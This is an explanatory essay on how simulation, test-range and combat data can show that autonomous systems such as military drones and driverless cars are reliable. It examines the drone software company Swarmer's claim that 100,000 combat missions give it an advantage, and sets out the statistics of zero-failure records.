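# Simulation and Operational Data as Evidence That Autonomous Systems Are Reliable

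## What it means to validate a system already in use

Validation means showing that a system does what its users need in the conditions where they use it. The maker of a kettle can do nearly all of that before the first sale. Autonomous systems, such as driverless cars and some drones, do at least part of a task without a person steering them. They are harder to validate because they meet conditions that nobody listed in advance, and their makers keep changing the software after delivery. They also produce a great deal of data about themselves in use, and some makers of military drone software claim that combat data give them something no laboratory or simulator can reproduce.

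In a hypothetical case, a pilot steers a small drone by radio while it films a truck from the air. Someone jams the radio, and the software on board then has to keep the truck in the camera's view without help for two minutes, after which the drone flies home with the video on a memory card. The manufacturer says that this works 95 times in 100, which may well be true, but nobody could check the claim as stated.

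### Ninety-five out of what?

Reliability is the probability that a system does its task without failure, for a stated time or number of missions, under stated conditions. Someone therefore has to define failure first. If an aircraft is tracking a truck, loses it behind a barn for four seconds and then finds it again, someone has to decide whether the flight counts as a success. *Challenges of Reliability Assessment and Enhancement in Autonomous Systems* (Jenihhin, Sonza Reorda and colleagues, 2019) calls this the subjective part of the job. The paper is mostly about computer hardware, where engineers can measure how often radiation upsets a circuit (a fault), and can trace whether a wrong value gets stored (an error) and whether the system then visibly misbehaves (a failure). They still have to judge which misbehavior matters and how much. As the paper notes, this leaves them room to argue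 for a milder classification, and a manufacturer defending a reliability figure can do the same.

A system can also be safe without being reliable, or reliable without being safe. A tracker that stops and sends the drone home at the first sign of uncertainty would do little harm but would constantly fail at its task. If a tracker switched to a similar truck halfway through, it would still score well in any log that records only whether some truck stayed in the frame.

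Reliability also depends on the stated conditions. An operational profile lists the conditions a system meets in use and how often each occurs. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (2021) traces the idea to Musa's work of 1993. Suppose the tracker holds the truck on 98 of 100 flights over open ground and on 68 of 100 over woodland. Two units running the same code can then accurately report different success rates. A unit that flies nine-tenths of its jammed missions over open ground and the rest over woodland will see the tracker work 95 times in 100, while a unit that splits its missions evenly will see it work 83 times in 100.

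The number also needs an exposure, which is the number of missions, hours or miles over which failures are counted. Nineteen good flights out of 20 and 1,900 out of 2,000 both come to 95 percent, but the second is much stronger evidence. With everything filled in, the claim is specific enough that it could turn out false. It might be that on jammed flights drawn from this unit's profile, with this version of the software, the chance of keeping the right truck in view for two minutes is 0.95.

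Checking the drone against its written specification is a separate job called verification. The glossary of the US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) defines verification as comparing a system with a specification requirement, and validation as comparing it with the operational need, "in the most realistic environment achievable." The tracker might find a lost truck within five seconds, as the specification demands, and still be useless on a road full of identical trucks. In *On the validation of complex systems operating in open contexts*, Poddey, Brade and colleagues (2019) attribute such failures to what they call the deductive gap. People make assumptions, many of them without noticing, each time they turn what they want into a specification and the specification into a product. If one of these assumptions is wrong, the product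 can meet its specification and still not do what people wanted.

The Department of Defense guidebook describes a flight test of an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network. The aircraft had already been through the mandatory airworthiness and safety processes. Before the test, a team of experts ran an extra hazard analysis and found 50 safety-critical issues that those processes had missed, which led to 49 changes in the test procedures. For example, the handover between human and software was sometimes ambiguous, and a jammed radio link forces such a handover.

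### Why a learned tracker is harder to check

The tracker on the drone is a neural network, and no programmer wrote down how to recognize a truck. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets out how the US military tests AI-enabled systems for operational use. It distinguishes these systems, which derive their decision logic from patterns in their training data, from conventional systems, whose logic people code by hand. Training is also partly random, so two runs on the same data can produce different models. The manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which the network learns from examples paired with the right answers. It leaves out reinforcement learning and generative AI, a fairly large exclusion, until test procedures for them mature.

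Looking inside the finished network does not help much. The Department of Defense guidebook describes a hypothetical car whose vision component treats a certain shade of red as a stop sign, whatever the shape. That component would appear to work on test photographs of real stop signs. Similarly, a tracker that had learned to detect "dark rectangle with a long shadow" instead of "truck" might work well all morning and fail at noon, when shadows are shorter.

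A complete specification would catch this, but Poddey and his colleagues argue that nobody can write one. In their account, every validation problem involves a purpose, a context and the thing built, and people cannot fully describe any of these. Users can say what the drone should do in a given situation, but they cannot list every situation in advance. The design determines which features of the world matter. Metal structures matter to a radar, while heat probably does not unless it disturbs the device. New features of the world also appear after release. In the group's thought experiment, an omniscient observer marks every combination of purpose, context and design as right or wrong, which would reduce validation to verification. Without that observer, developers work from simplified models of the world and find out later what they left out.

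Ordinary software has some of this problem too. The Department of Defense concedes in its guidebook that large programs can be nearly impossible to analyze thoroughly, even without machine learning. It puts the number of possible combinations of weather, terrain, clutter and enemy action that an autonomous system may encounter in the billions to trillions. Having so many possible conditions matters less for a steel beam, because an engineer can test a few loads and use physics to predict how the beam will behave under the loads in between. But learned components may have no underlying physical model that consistently predicts their output, and a small change in input can change the answer.

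An adversarial example is an input that differs only slightly from one the network classifies correctly but gets a different label. In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) think it unhelpful to ask only whether such inputs exist, since a network without any is very rarely achievable. They estimate what share of the inputs near a given point the network misclassifies, then combine this with the operational profile to get the probability that it will misclassify an input drawn at random from those expected in real use. They use that probability in an assurance case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use.

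This improves on a bare accuracy score, but it applies only to single inputs. At 30 frames a second, the tracker processes 3,600 frames in its two minutes, and a tree that spoils one frame will usually spoil the next, so the error rate per frame cannot easily be converted into a rate per flight, such as 95 in 100.

### Three uses of one recording

A drone becomes a fielded system once its real users are using it for its real task. The telemetry, video and outcome reports from those flights are operational data, and they are also combat data if the unit is fighting a live enemy. Synthetic data, by contrast, come from a simulator or a generative model. Suppose the unit flies 1,000 jammed missions and 600 drones return with their memory cards. On 570 of those cards, or 95 percent, the truck stays in view for the full two minutes, which matches the manufacturer's number.

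The 600 cards are excellent material for training the next model. They show real trucks through real dust, from angles nobody would have thought to stage, and 30 of them show the tracker failing, which are the examples a developer most wants. If the collection is lopsided, the developer can add synthetic images of whatever is scarce.

Checking or correcting a simulator requires a different kind of record. An engineer sets the simulated wind, light and truck to match a recorded flight, runs the simulation, and compares the two results. The difference between them is called the simulation-to-reality gap. The Department of Defense guidebook recommends comparing the spread of results as well as the average. To make these comparisons, the engineer needs to know where the truck was and what the jammer was doing, which good video alone may not show. A few dozen well-instrumented flights could be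 more useful for this than all 600 cards.

The cards are nearly useless for estimating how often the fielded system fails. Four hundred drones did not come back. If the tracker lost the truck on every one of those flights, it worked on 570 of 1,000, or 57 percent. If it never lost the truck on those flights and the drones went down for other reasons, it worked on 970, or 97 percent. The cards cannot narrow that range, because tracker failures may be why the other cards are missing. This is selection bias, error that arises when the cases on record differ systematically from the cases that occurred. Collecting more cards does not fix it, since 6,000 cards from 10,000 flights would leave the same range.

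Even if every drone had come back, the estimate would fail if the developer had already trained on the cards, because a network can fit its training examples very closely and do badly on new ones. The Department of Defense manual rules out using training data to judge operational performance and divides data into four sets. Developers train the model on one set and tune it on another from the same population. They share a third with the testers. The fourth, the independent test set, stays hidden from the developers, shares no examples with the other sets, and deliberately includes unfamiliar conditions. It may contain synthetic data, which the testers must identify. Retraining also changes the system being evaluated. After the developer trains on the 600 flights, the unit receives a new tracker that has not flown any missions, and the 95 percent estimate, if it was ever right, applied to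 the old tracker.

How people choose the cases matters just as much. Dong and colleagues distinguish testing to find failures from testing to estimate how often they occur. A team looking for failures would be right to fly drones at dusk among trees, but its failure rate would not be a guide to ordinary use. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* describes a method by Guerriero and colleagues that serves both aims by drawing cases from operational data in a way that exposes many misclassifications and still gives an unbiased estimate. Correcting for selective sampling generally requires knowing each case's chance of entering the sample, which nobody knows for drones that never returned.

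Even a sound reliability estimate can become outdated through distribution shift, a difference between the conditions or outcomes in the data used to build or test a system and those it encounters later. This can happen when snow falls or the unit moves to a city. The Department of Defense therefore requires its testers to detect distribution shift promptly and its program managers to set criteria for when a fielded system must be tested again.

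### From the simulator to real use

Evidence for the 95 percent can also come from outside the war. Engineers can test the tracker over its two minutes in software, on a bench or on a test range. Each successive setting replaces something they had assumed with the real thing.

In a pure software simulation, the camera, the dust, the truck driver and the jammer are all models. Only the tracker's code is real, and only if the developer runs the same code that flies, as the Department of Defense guidebook advises where practical. Simulation lets engineers run a huge number of flights, including ones too dangerous to try for real. Running the simulated clock faster than real time can reduce realism, because some decision software runs properly only in real time. Engineers also have to assume how often each condition occurs. If they put woodland into one flight in ten, the overall success rate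 depends on that choice. The guidebook treats simulation as a complement to live testing and warns against using it as a replacement.

In hardware-in-the-loop testing, the drone's own computer, sometimes with its camera or autopilot, sits on a bench while a simulator feeds it signals. (In the guidebook, HITL means human in the loop, not hardware in the loop.) The processor's speed and delays are real, but everything outside the connected hardware is still simulated. Testing on the real processor matters for learned components because developers often shrink a network to fit a small chip, and the Department of Defense manual tells testers to consider how this compression affects the model.

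In a range test, the drone actually flies, and the air, the light, the truck and the transmitter that jams the link are all real. The trial counts as an operational test if it is planned, typical users work a production-like system in realistic conditions, and someone other than the developer judges the result. Testers know where the truck was, and they can fly the same two minutes again. They sometimes assume that a stand-in aircraft adequately represents the real one, because the software under test can run on anything from a foam hobby plane to a QF-16, a fighter jet converted into a target drone. More often, they assume how an enemy would behave, since a colleague runs the jammer and the truck driver has no reason to be afraid. The Department of Defense admits in its guidebook that realistic data on how adversaries would behave in a future conflict are unavailable, and that those adversaries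 actively conceal and mislead.

Combat data comes from encounters with real opponents instead of stand-ins. The driver wants to escape and the person operating the jammer wants the drone to fail, which is the strongest argument for using this data. Validation now depends on assumptions about the record. Nobody chose the conditions or measured the truck's position independently, and nobody can repeat the flight. An outcome report may come from someone who saw very little. The enemy also changes its behavior in response to the system, which alters the conditions the system meets. This is called adversary adaptation. If the drones follow trucks well in May, by June the drivers may keep to the woods, where this tracker works 68 times in 100.

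## What developers claim for combat data

Swarmer sells software that lets one person control several drones at once. Serhii Kupriienko and Alex Fink founded the company in May 2023. It is based in Austin, Texas, and has teams in Ukraine, Poland and Estonia. In March 2026 it went public at $5 a share. The prospectus opens with a letter in which the non-executive chairman tells investors why the company's experience in Ukraine should matter to them (Swarmer, 2026).

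Swarmer's chairman wrote in the company's prospectus that its software had flown on more than 100,000 missions in active combat. Swarmer uses telemetry, sensor data and user feedback from these missions to improve the software, then sends out the improved version and collects more data. According to the chairman, this cycle "creates a compounding advantage that cannot be replicated in laboratories or simulations." Elsewhere in the prospectus, the company adds that rivals without access to such data face limits "regardless of their engineering resources."

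The chairman also reported seeing countless inventions look good in tests and then fail under operational pressure, and gave this as a reason to care about combat. That is an argument about validation. If success in a test does not guarantee success in a war, investors should ask for evidence from a war. The cycle of deploying and improving is an argument about training. The letter combines the two arguments, but software can learn a great deal from combat and still fail often in it.

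Five months later Fink, who runs the US side of the company, made a weaker claim than the chairman's. In Swarmer's release of August 2026, he credited the advantage to the volume of data from Ukraine and said that labs and test ranges could not replicate it. Volume is the easiest thing for a simulator to match, because engineers can run as many flights as their computing budget allows. Matching the cycle is much harder, since it requires an enemy who responds to what the drones do.

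### What the 100,000 missions were

There is no obvious reason to doubt the number itself. *Swarming drones could overwhelm air defenses, changing the future of combat* (Jacobs, September 2025) reported that Swarmer claimed more than 82,000 operations. That is nearly 5,000 a month since April 2024, when the company says it first deployed in combat. At that pace the total would have passed 100,000 around the turn of the year, and by February 2026 Swarmer was claiming more than 100,000.

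Swarmer still reported a count of more than 100,000 in its third-quarter results, published in November 2026. At the earlier pace, the count would have been close to 150,000. The company may have left a round number in its standard text, or its work in Ukraine may have slowed. In May its finance chief, Brooks Ensign, told investors to expect no further revenue from the company's historically largest customer there.

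It is less clear what the software did on these missions. The prospectus counts missions by drones "equipped with" the software, at "varying degrees of autonomy." In the August release, Swarmer wrote at the top that its technology had supported more than 100,000 missions and at the bottom that it had completed them. Completing a mission suggests that the software flew the drone, but supporting one could mean only relaying the video.

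Fink gave some of these details on the company's first earnings call, in May 2026. According to MarketBeat's *Swarmer Q1 Earnings Call Highlights*, a machine-written summary of the call, he said that the early missions were fairly simple, such as reconnaissance with several drones. On some earlier missions, the software flew the drones to the target area and back, and a pilot took over for the engagement. On later ones, operators marked targets on a screen and the system assigned drones to them.

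These are different tasks, with different chances of failure. If a pilot flies the hardest minute by hand and it goes well, the mission provides no evidence about whether the software could have done it. If the pilot takes over early because the software is drifting off course, the mission may still be counted, perhaps as a success. The hypothetical tracker matters only when someone jams the radio, so a thousand flights with a clear signal would raise the mission count without adding any evidence about the tracker.

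Drones described as "equipped" with Swarmer's software could soon include some that get no autonomy from it. In the first quarter of 2026, Swarmer won a contract worth about $2.9 million from Meta Bureau, a drone producer in Kyiv. Meta Bureau chose the full autonomy software for some of its drones and a base system, Swarmer OS, for the rest. Fink said the base system provides encryption, secure messaging between drones and video streaming, but no autonomy.

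The missions are also evidence only about small groups of drones, so they don't show how reliably a swarm of a hundred would work. Swarmer's August release describes the product as a way for one operator to control hundreds of platforms. On the May call, however, Fink said that deployments in Ukraine started with three drones and grew to roughly eight to ten in some cases. Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian drone swarm startup Swarmer raises $18 mn* (2025) quotes Kupriienko as saying the previous autumn that one operator could potentially control 20 or more, but that the numbers in practice were lower because each drone needs a team to carry, prepare and check it.

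All of this concerns exposure. To give a failure rate, Swarmer would also have to say how many missions failed and what it counted as a failure. The August release gives neither. It also does not compare the software with pilots flying the same missions by hand, which would at least show whether the software helped, and it mentions no outside check of the mission record. A prospectus is more formal, but its cover warns that the US Securities and Exchange Commission has not passed judgment on its accuracy.

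It is also unclear when the record began, because the prospectus dates deployment to April 2024 in one place and to 2023 in another. One date may refer to trials and the other to combat. A difference of a few months hardly changes the total, but it makes it harder to work out which version of the software flew which missions.

Sales are a crude check on the software. Drone makers and soldiers see failures that outsiders never hear about, so if they keep paying for it, it probably does something useful. Swarmer's sales are very small for software with 100,000 missions behind it. Its revenue was $309,920 for all of 2025. In the third quarter of 2026 it was $25,554, against operating expenses of about $9.4 million.

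Fink says revenue trails use because armed forces buy slowly. Accounting rules also delay revenue. Swarmer's second-quarter results (2026) show invoices of $1.5 million for the licenses on Meta Bureau's SkyKnight drones, but the company could recognize only $0.2 million of that as revenue in the quarter. The contracted value of those licenses also rose from $2.9 million to $3.9 million, which is a mildly good sign for the software, but sales this small are still compatible with almost any failure rate.

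### A hundred test flights

The August release was mainly about a partnership with Oak Grove Technologies, a US defense contractor. In late 2025 the two companies finished installing Swarmer's software on Oak Grove's Chimera uncrewed aircraft and testing it in Eastern Europe, in a wide range of weather and on various missions. According to the release, about 100 test flights "validated" the software's autonomous capabilities. Fink's remark that test ranges cannot replicate what the company has appears a few paragraphs later.

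Someone could believe that only combat can teach the software certain things and still want test flights to find out whether it works on a new aircraft, so the two positions do not quite contradict each other. The new aircraft may carry different sensors and radios and respond differently to the same command. But the Chimera's hundred test flights do count against the idea that 100,000 missions settle the question of reliability, because the flights would have been unnecessary if the question were settled.

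The companies do not report how many of the 100 flights failed or what would have counted as a failure. Oak Grove's chief executive, Mark Gross, said that his company tested the software alongside special operations personnel, so the users may well have been realistic. But the release mentions no independent judge, only the two partners, both of which hope to sell the product. The aircraft stayed overseas for more testing and training, then returned to Oak Grove's headquarters in early 2026 so that both companies could act on what they had learned. Doing so is sensible engineering, but it means that the version for sale may differ from the one that flew.

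### Who can get the data

The phrase "regardless of their engineering resources" implies that access to combat data is the scarce resource, so it matters how scarce that access is. Ukraine keeps a large classified archive of combat drone footage, the Universal Military Dataset. Jacobs reports that Ukrainian defense groups believe this archive gives them an edge over foreign competitors when training models. But access to the archive is a political decision that the government can change. In March 2026 Ukraine launched a program that lets partners train models on front-line data. A foreign company with good engineers might now be able to learn from the war without having sent any drones to it.

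Swarmer can reasonably reply that its logs record the messages its drones exchanged and the plan the software chose when one of them dropped out, which video does not contain. Video of trucks and trenches helps a model recognize them, but the logs could be worth more for software that coordinates drones, and a rival cannot get them from an archive of footage.

However, a rival can collect its own combat data. Auterion, a US-German company, had a Pentagon contract in 2025 to deliver 33,000 AI-equipped kits for drones in Ukraine. Buyers could upgrade the kits with Nemyx, Auterion's swarming software, which had not yet been used in combat. If Ukrainian units use it, Auterion will soon have combat logs too. On this view, Swarmer has a head start of a year or two, which is valuable in a young market, but others can catch up.

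Swarmer is also looking for more data. In 2026 it formed a partnership with Brightline Interactive, partly to get more operational data for training its models. In June it signed a memorandum with Molfar Intelligence, a Kyiv firm whose work has featured in International Criminal Court proceedings, to add that firm's verified battlefield datasets. The two companies expect this to improve recognition accuracy and reliability. So 100,000 missions evidently did not supply all the data needed to train the models. One plausible gap is confirmation of what the drones filmed. When a drone films a shape in a line of trees, someone else often has to establish whether it was a truck.

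### Why a simulator may fall short

The best case for combat data starts with jamming, which interrupts the messages that drones must constantly exchange to work as a group. If the link between each pair of drones either works or fails, three drones have three links and eight possible patterns of working and broken links. Ten drones have 45 links and 2^45 patterns, or about 35 trillion.

Engineers could easily simulate a random sample of those patterns, but they would lack the operational profile, meaning they would not know which patterns actually occur. A jammer behind a hill will tend to cut off neighboring drones together, so the links do not fail independently. Its crew may move it the next day or switch frequencies the next week, and a unit 30 kilometers away may face entirely different equipment. Combat logs are the obvious place to look for the operational profile.

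Targets cause a similar problem. A simulator designer will probably start by modeling a clean truck. In a war, crews cover trucks with nets and branches and weld cages onto them, and wrecks that look roughly like working trucks sit beside the road for months. The designer can add all of this after hearing about it, but very often the first person to see a new kind of cover is someone watching video from the front.

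Soldiers also use equipment in ways its designers did not plan. Kupriienko told an interviewer that someone just out of school can master Swarmer's system in half an hour, while an experienced pilot needs a few hours because of all the "what if?" questions, which Kupriienko considers the most valuable kind. Poddey and colleagues argued that nobody can list every situation in advance, and these pilots are effectively adding to the list. Some of their questions can be answered only by trying the system in the field.

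Finally, a simulated jammer does only what its programmer thought of, or what a search algorithm can find within the programmer's rules, but a real enemy can step outside those rules and has every reason to. No amount of computing power can supply the missing information, because it depends on decisions the enemy has not made yet.

This is a strong argument, but it is hard to reconcile with the word "compounding." An advantage compounds if old data keep their value as new data accumulate. If jamming really changes from week to week, logs from the spring of 2024 describe jamming that may no longer exist. Some of the data will stay useful, such as records of how dust scatters light or how a loaded drone handles in gusty wind, but simulators are best at exactly this kind of physics. They miss the enemy's latest tactics, and data on those tactics go out of date fastest.

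The chairman's version of the claim is less vulnerable to this than Fink's. If the advantage lies in the cycle, old logs can lose much of their value without much harm to the company, as long as new ones keep arriving and engineers act on them quickly. The company would then be selling a service that depends on continued access to a front line. The mission count has been listed as "more than 100,000" since February, which is little evidence of how fast the cycle now runs.

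### The case for synthetic data

Companies that make synthetic data also have a good case, based largely on labels. To train a model to find trucks, a developer usually needs pictures in which the trucks are already marked. With combat video, a person has to outline them by hand, sometimes around a gray smudge that may not be a truck. With a synthetic picture, the software placed the truck, so it can supply the exact outline, the distance and how much of the truck a tree is hiding without anyone marking them. Defence Blog's *Sweden and France make AI that learns itself in combat* describes the products of one such company, AI Verse, and reports that labeling a single real photograph in the same detail would take hours.

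Synthetic data also cover rare events. If a truck fords a river, half under water, on one mission in 5,000, a record of 100,000 missions would contain about 20 examples, assuming that all the recordings came back. A simulator could produce 20,000, with the water at any depth and the sun at any angle. It could also change one condition at a time, so that a developer can learn whether the water or the glare causes the model's errors.

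The usual objection to synthetic images is that models trained on them do worse on real ones. AI Verse argues that it deals with this gap by simulating the sensor as well as the scene. It models the heat that objects give off in infrared, the distortion of a particular lens, the blur at a given shutter speed, the haze over a given distance and the way different surfaces reflect light. AI Verse has an interest in making this claim, and Swarmer has an interest in claiming the opposite, so experiments are better evidence than either company's statements.

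Even perfect rendering would only make a truck look right to the camera. Developers would still have to decide which trucks to draw, what to cover them with, such as netting, and how often to put them in woodland. They could base those choices on a few hundred real combat recordings, then render many thousands of scenes. Combat data would still be essential, but developers would need far less of it than a count of 100,000 missions suggests.

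The two companies' claims also partly concern different tasks. AI Verse makes synthetic images, which help a model recognize objects. Swarmer mainly coordinates drones under jamming, and simulating lens distortion accurately will not help much with that. Synthetic images might be good enough for recognition while nothing yet replaces combat logs for coordination.

### Four claims in one

A company that says its combat data cannot be replicated may be making any of four claims, each of which would need different evidence.

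Developers' most modest claim is that combat data train better models. This is quite likely true, since examples from the place where people will use a model generally help. To support the claim, developers still need to compare combat data with an equal amount of synthetic data, which might help just as much. A model trained with combat data might outperform the same model trained without them simply because it had more examples.

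A much bolder claim is that nothing other than combat data could do the same. Swarmer cannot establish this by counting its own missions, because the claim is about what other developers can do, and a single rival that did as well without combat data would refute it. "Cannot be replicated" is also ambiguous. It could mean that nobody can rerun a week of fighting in a laboratory, but data from any other real-world activity are unique in the same sense. The more interesting meaning is that nobody could match the resulting software's performance by other means, and whether that is true remains open.

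Developers also suggest, with phrases such as "battle-tested", that the combat record proves their software reliable. But software can improve and still be unreliable. If combat data raised the tracker's success rate from 50 flights in 100 to 70, that would be a large improvement, but the tracker would still lose the truck on 30 flights in 100. Heavy use doesn't prove reliability either, because soldiers will keep flying a cheap drone that often fails if the alternative is worse.

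Finally, developers claim that the benefit of combat data carries over to other wars, and Swarmer's plans depend on this. In November 2026 Fink described the company's aim as bringing combat-tested technology from Ukraine to allied nations. Swarmer has made Rakuten its exclusive distributor in Japan, is working with Oak Grove on systems for US special operations forces, and has agreed to buy Ratel Robotics, a Ukrainian maker of ground vehicles. It is also looking at coastal restoration with Florida International University, work in which its drones would presumably not face jamming.

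Swarmer's argument against simulators, that conditions keep changing, also weakens the case for applying its Ukrainian combat data elsewhere. If last month's jamming in one part of Ukraine is a poor guide to this month's, it may be a worse guide to the jamming around a Japanese island. Swarmer seems to accept that new settings need new evidence. It flew the Chimera about 100 times before offering it to American customers, and on the May call Fink described a recent demonstration with small drones as an early validation step for partners in the region.

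## How much a record of operation can prove

Swarmer has not said how many of its 100,000 missions failed. The best case for the company is that none did, and simple algebra is enough to work out what that record would show.

### A record with no failures

Suppose the software fails on each mission with the same probability, p, and no mission affects another. Each mission then has a 1 − p chance of going well, and the chance that n of them in a row go well is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that a clean run leaves reasonably plausible, set that chance to 5 percent and solve for p:

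p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is the 95 percent upper limit on the failure probability. If the true rate were any higher, a record with no failures would occur less than one time in 20. Except for short records, the limit is very close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular adverse event among their own patients, provided they had operated on more than 30. With 20 failure-free trials, the shortcut gives 15 percent and the exact formula gives 13.9 percent, so the approximation is still close.

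At 95 percent confidence, a claim of 99 percent reliability requires 299 trials without a failure, and the hypothetical drone manufacturer's claim of 95 percent reliability for its tracker requires 59. A hundred thousand missions without a failure would support a failure rate below about 1 in 33,000, which would be excellent for a cheap drone.

However, n includes only missions on which the software did the task in question. If jamming brought the tracker into use on only 2,000 (a number invented for illustration) of the 100,000 missions, the upper limit on its failure rate is about 1 in 670. Even if all of the roughly 100 Chimera test flights had gone perfectly, the failure rate could be as high as 3 percent.

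The calculation also assumes that flights are independent, which isn't true of flights made on the same afternoon against the same jammer. In the extreme case, flights come in batches of ten that all succeed or all fail together. Two thousand flights then count as only 200 independent trials, and the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 0.15 percent to 1.5 percent. Real flights fall somewhere between full independence and this extreme, but outsiders can't tell where if the developer reports only the total number of flights.

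Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009), in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, criticize treating 3 as a reasonable ceiling on the number of future failures. If the true failure rate were at the limit, the next 100,000 missions would bring three failures on average, and more than three about a third of the time.

The upper limit on a failure rate is also a poor substitute for an estimate of that rate. Suppose a new tracker has flown 50 times without failing, while the old one has failed 3 times in 100. The new tracker's limit is about 6 percent and the old one's observed rate is 3 percent, so a unit that compared those two numbers would keep the old tracker because the new one had flown less. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that cautious limits can backfire like this when people use them in later decisions. It recommends being "candid" instead,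 by using everything already known about the system and carrying the full range of uncertainty into the decision. This is good advice for someone choosing between trackers, but it is harder to follow when the person supplying the background knowledge is also selling the tracker.

### Records that contain failures

Nearly the same calculation works when some missions fail. Instead of the chance of no failures, take the chance of k failures or fewer in n missions:

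P(k or fewer) = Σ, for i from 0 to k, of [n! / (i! (n − i)!)] × p^i × (1 − p)^(n − i)

The upper limit is again the value of p that makes this 5 percent. A computer has to find it by trial and error, but for long records the answer is still a fixed number divided by n. That number is 3.0 with no failures, 4.7 with one, 6.3 with two and about 17 with ten. A developer who wants to support a claim of 99 percent reliability needs 299 missions with no failures, 473 with one or 628 with two. The developer should also choose the number of missions beforehand, because one who keeps adding missions until the result looks good will pass bad software more than 5 percent of the time.

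Records of 19 good flights out of 20 and 1,900 out of 2,000 both show a 5 percent failure rate. But the shorter record is consistent with a true failure rate of nearly 22 percent, while the longer one rules out anything much above 6 percent.

Estimating a failure rate precisely is harder than showing that it lies below some limit, and the precision depends mostly on how many failures have been observed. According to Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the US research organization RAND, estimating a rate to within a fraction δ of its value with 95 percent confidence requires about (1.96/δ)² failures. For a precision of 20 percent, that is 96 failures. The more reliable the system, the longer it takes to observe that many. A tracker that fails on 5 percent of flights would produce them in about 1,900 flights, but one that fails once in 33,000 flights would need more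 than 3 million.

### Failures too rare to count

Kalra and Paddock wanted to know how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that they kill no more people than human drivers do. Americans drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year, and 32,719 people died on US roads in 2013, which comes to 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The RAND calculation treats each mile as a trial. If R is the chance of getting through a mile without a death and C is the confidence required, the number of miles needed without any deaths is

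n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

For a confidence C of 0.95 and a per-mile reliability R of 0.9999999891, the required number of failure-free miles, n, is 275 million. The rule of three gives the same answer, because this R means 1.09 failures per 100 million miles, and 3 divided by that rate is 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles by 2015.

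One death during the test driving would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. With no deaths, lowering the confidence level to 50 percent, which the car industry sometimes accepts for components, would reduce the requirement to about 64 million miles, but few people would accept that level for a car they ride in.

The same fleet would need 8.8 billion miles and 400 years to measure the death rate to within 20 percent. Kalra and Paddock also asked how many miles it would take to show that the cars were 20 percent safer than human drivers. RAND's summary table, reproduced in Fadaie's *The State of Modeling, Simulation, and Data Utilization within Industry* (2019), gives 11 billion, while *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) attributes a figure of 5 billion to RAND. Both figures come from the same formula. A fleet that really was 20 percent safer would have only about an even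 chance of passing the test with 5 billion miles, and an 80 percent chance with 11 billion.

*Automated Driving System Safety* criticizes RAND, the driver-assistance supplier Mobileye and the carmaker Volvo for relying on the bell curve, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. It proposes separate limits for records with zero to ten fatal crashes. The criticism is fair when the bell curve is applied to a handful of deaths. It does not affect the estimate of 275 million miles, which uses the exact binomial formula, and it hardly affects the estimate of 8.8 billion miles, which assumes 96 deaths.

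Less severe failures are much easier to study because they are common. Driving 3.9 million miles without a reported injury would be enough to show that a fleet matches the human injury rate, and 1.6 million miles without a reported crash would be enough for the crash rate. The RAND result is therefore sometimes quoted too broadly, since the record of a fleet of ordinary size can provide a great deal of evidence about how often its cars crash, though very little about how often they kill people.

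Engineers faced this problem long before driverless cars. In 1993 Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered flight software that could fail no more than once in a billion ten-hour flights. Such software would run for an average of 10 billion hours between failures. A tester running one copy would wait more than a million years, on average, to see a failure, or 114 years if running 10,000 copies at once. Even then, one failure is far too few for a good estimate.

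Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, then looked for ways around this. One idea was to track how a program's failure rate falls as programmers fix its bugs, and extrapolate. In the experiment they used, the rate fell from 98 percent of inputs to 0.08 percent over six bugs. The points lay roughly on a line on a logarithmic scale, and extending it to the required rate meant removing 23 bugs. But the last bugs would show up so rarely that finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years. The estimate also assumes that the line stays straight where nobody has data.

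Another idea was to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two will fail together about three times in a trillion runs. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption by running 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, and found far more shared failures than independence would predict. Some inputs are harder than others, so two trackers trained by different companies may well lose the same truck in the same cloud of dust.

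Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by a different route. They used Bayesian inference, in which an observer starts with a degree of belief and revises it as evidence comes in. An observer who knows nothing about a program to begin with, and watches it run for t₀ hours without failing, should put the chance of its surviving another t hours at

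t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, this probability is one half, so an observer who has seen 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of seeing 1,000 more. For the same assurance about a million hours after a 1,000-hour test, most of the observer's confidence must come from what they believed before the test.

That belief could come from a developer's earlier successes, but Littlewood and Strigini found that these are weaker evidence than people expect. If a method has produced n sufficiently reliable products in n attempts, and the observer knew nothing beforehand, the chance that the next product will also be reliable enough is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes in ten attempts give 92 percent, which is far from certainty. The calculation also assumes that the new product is similar to the old ones, and nobody had a good way to measure how similar two pieces of software were.

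Mass use can eventually supply the evidence. Littlewood and Strigini's example was the Bell telephone switches in the United States, which reportedly stayed within a limit of three minutes of downtime a year, at least until a large outage in January 1990. The strongest point in favor of operational data is that thousands of copies in daily use accumulate more hours than any test program could, although by then people already depend on the system.

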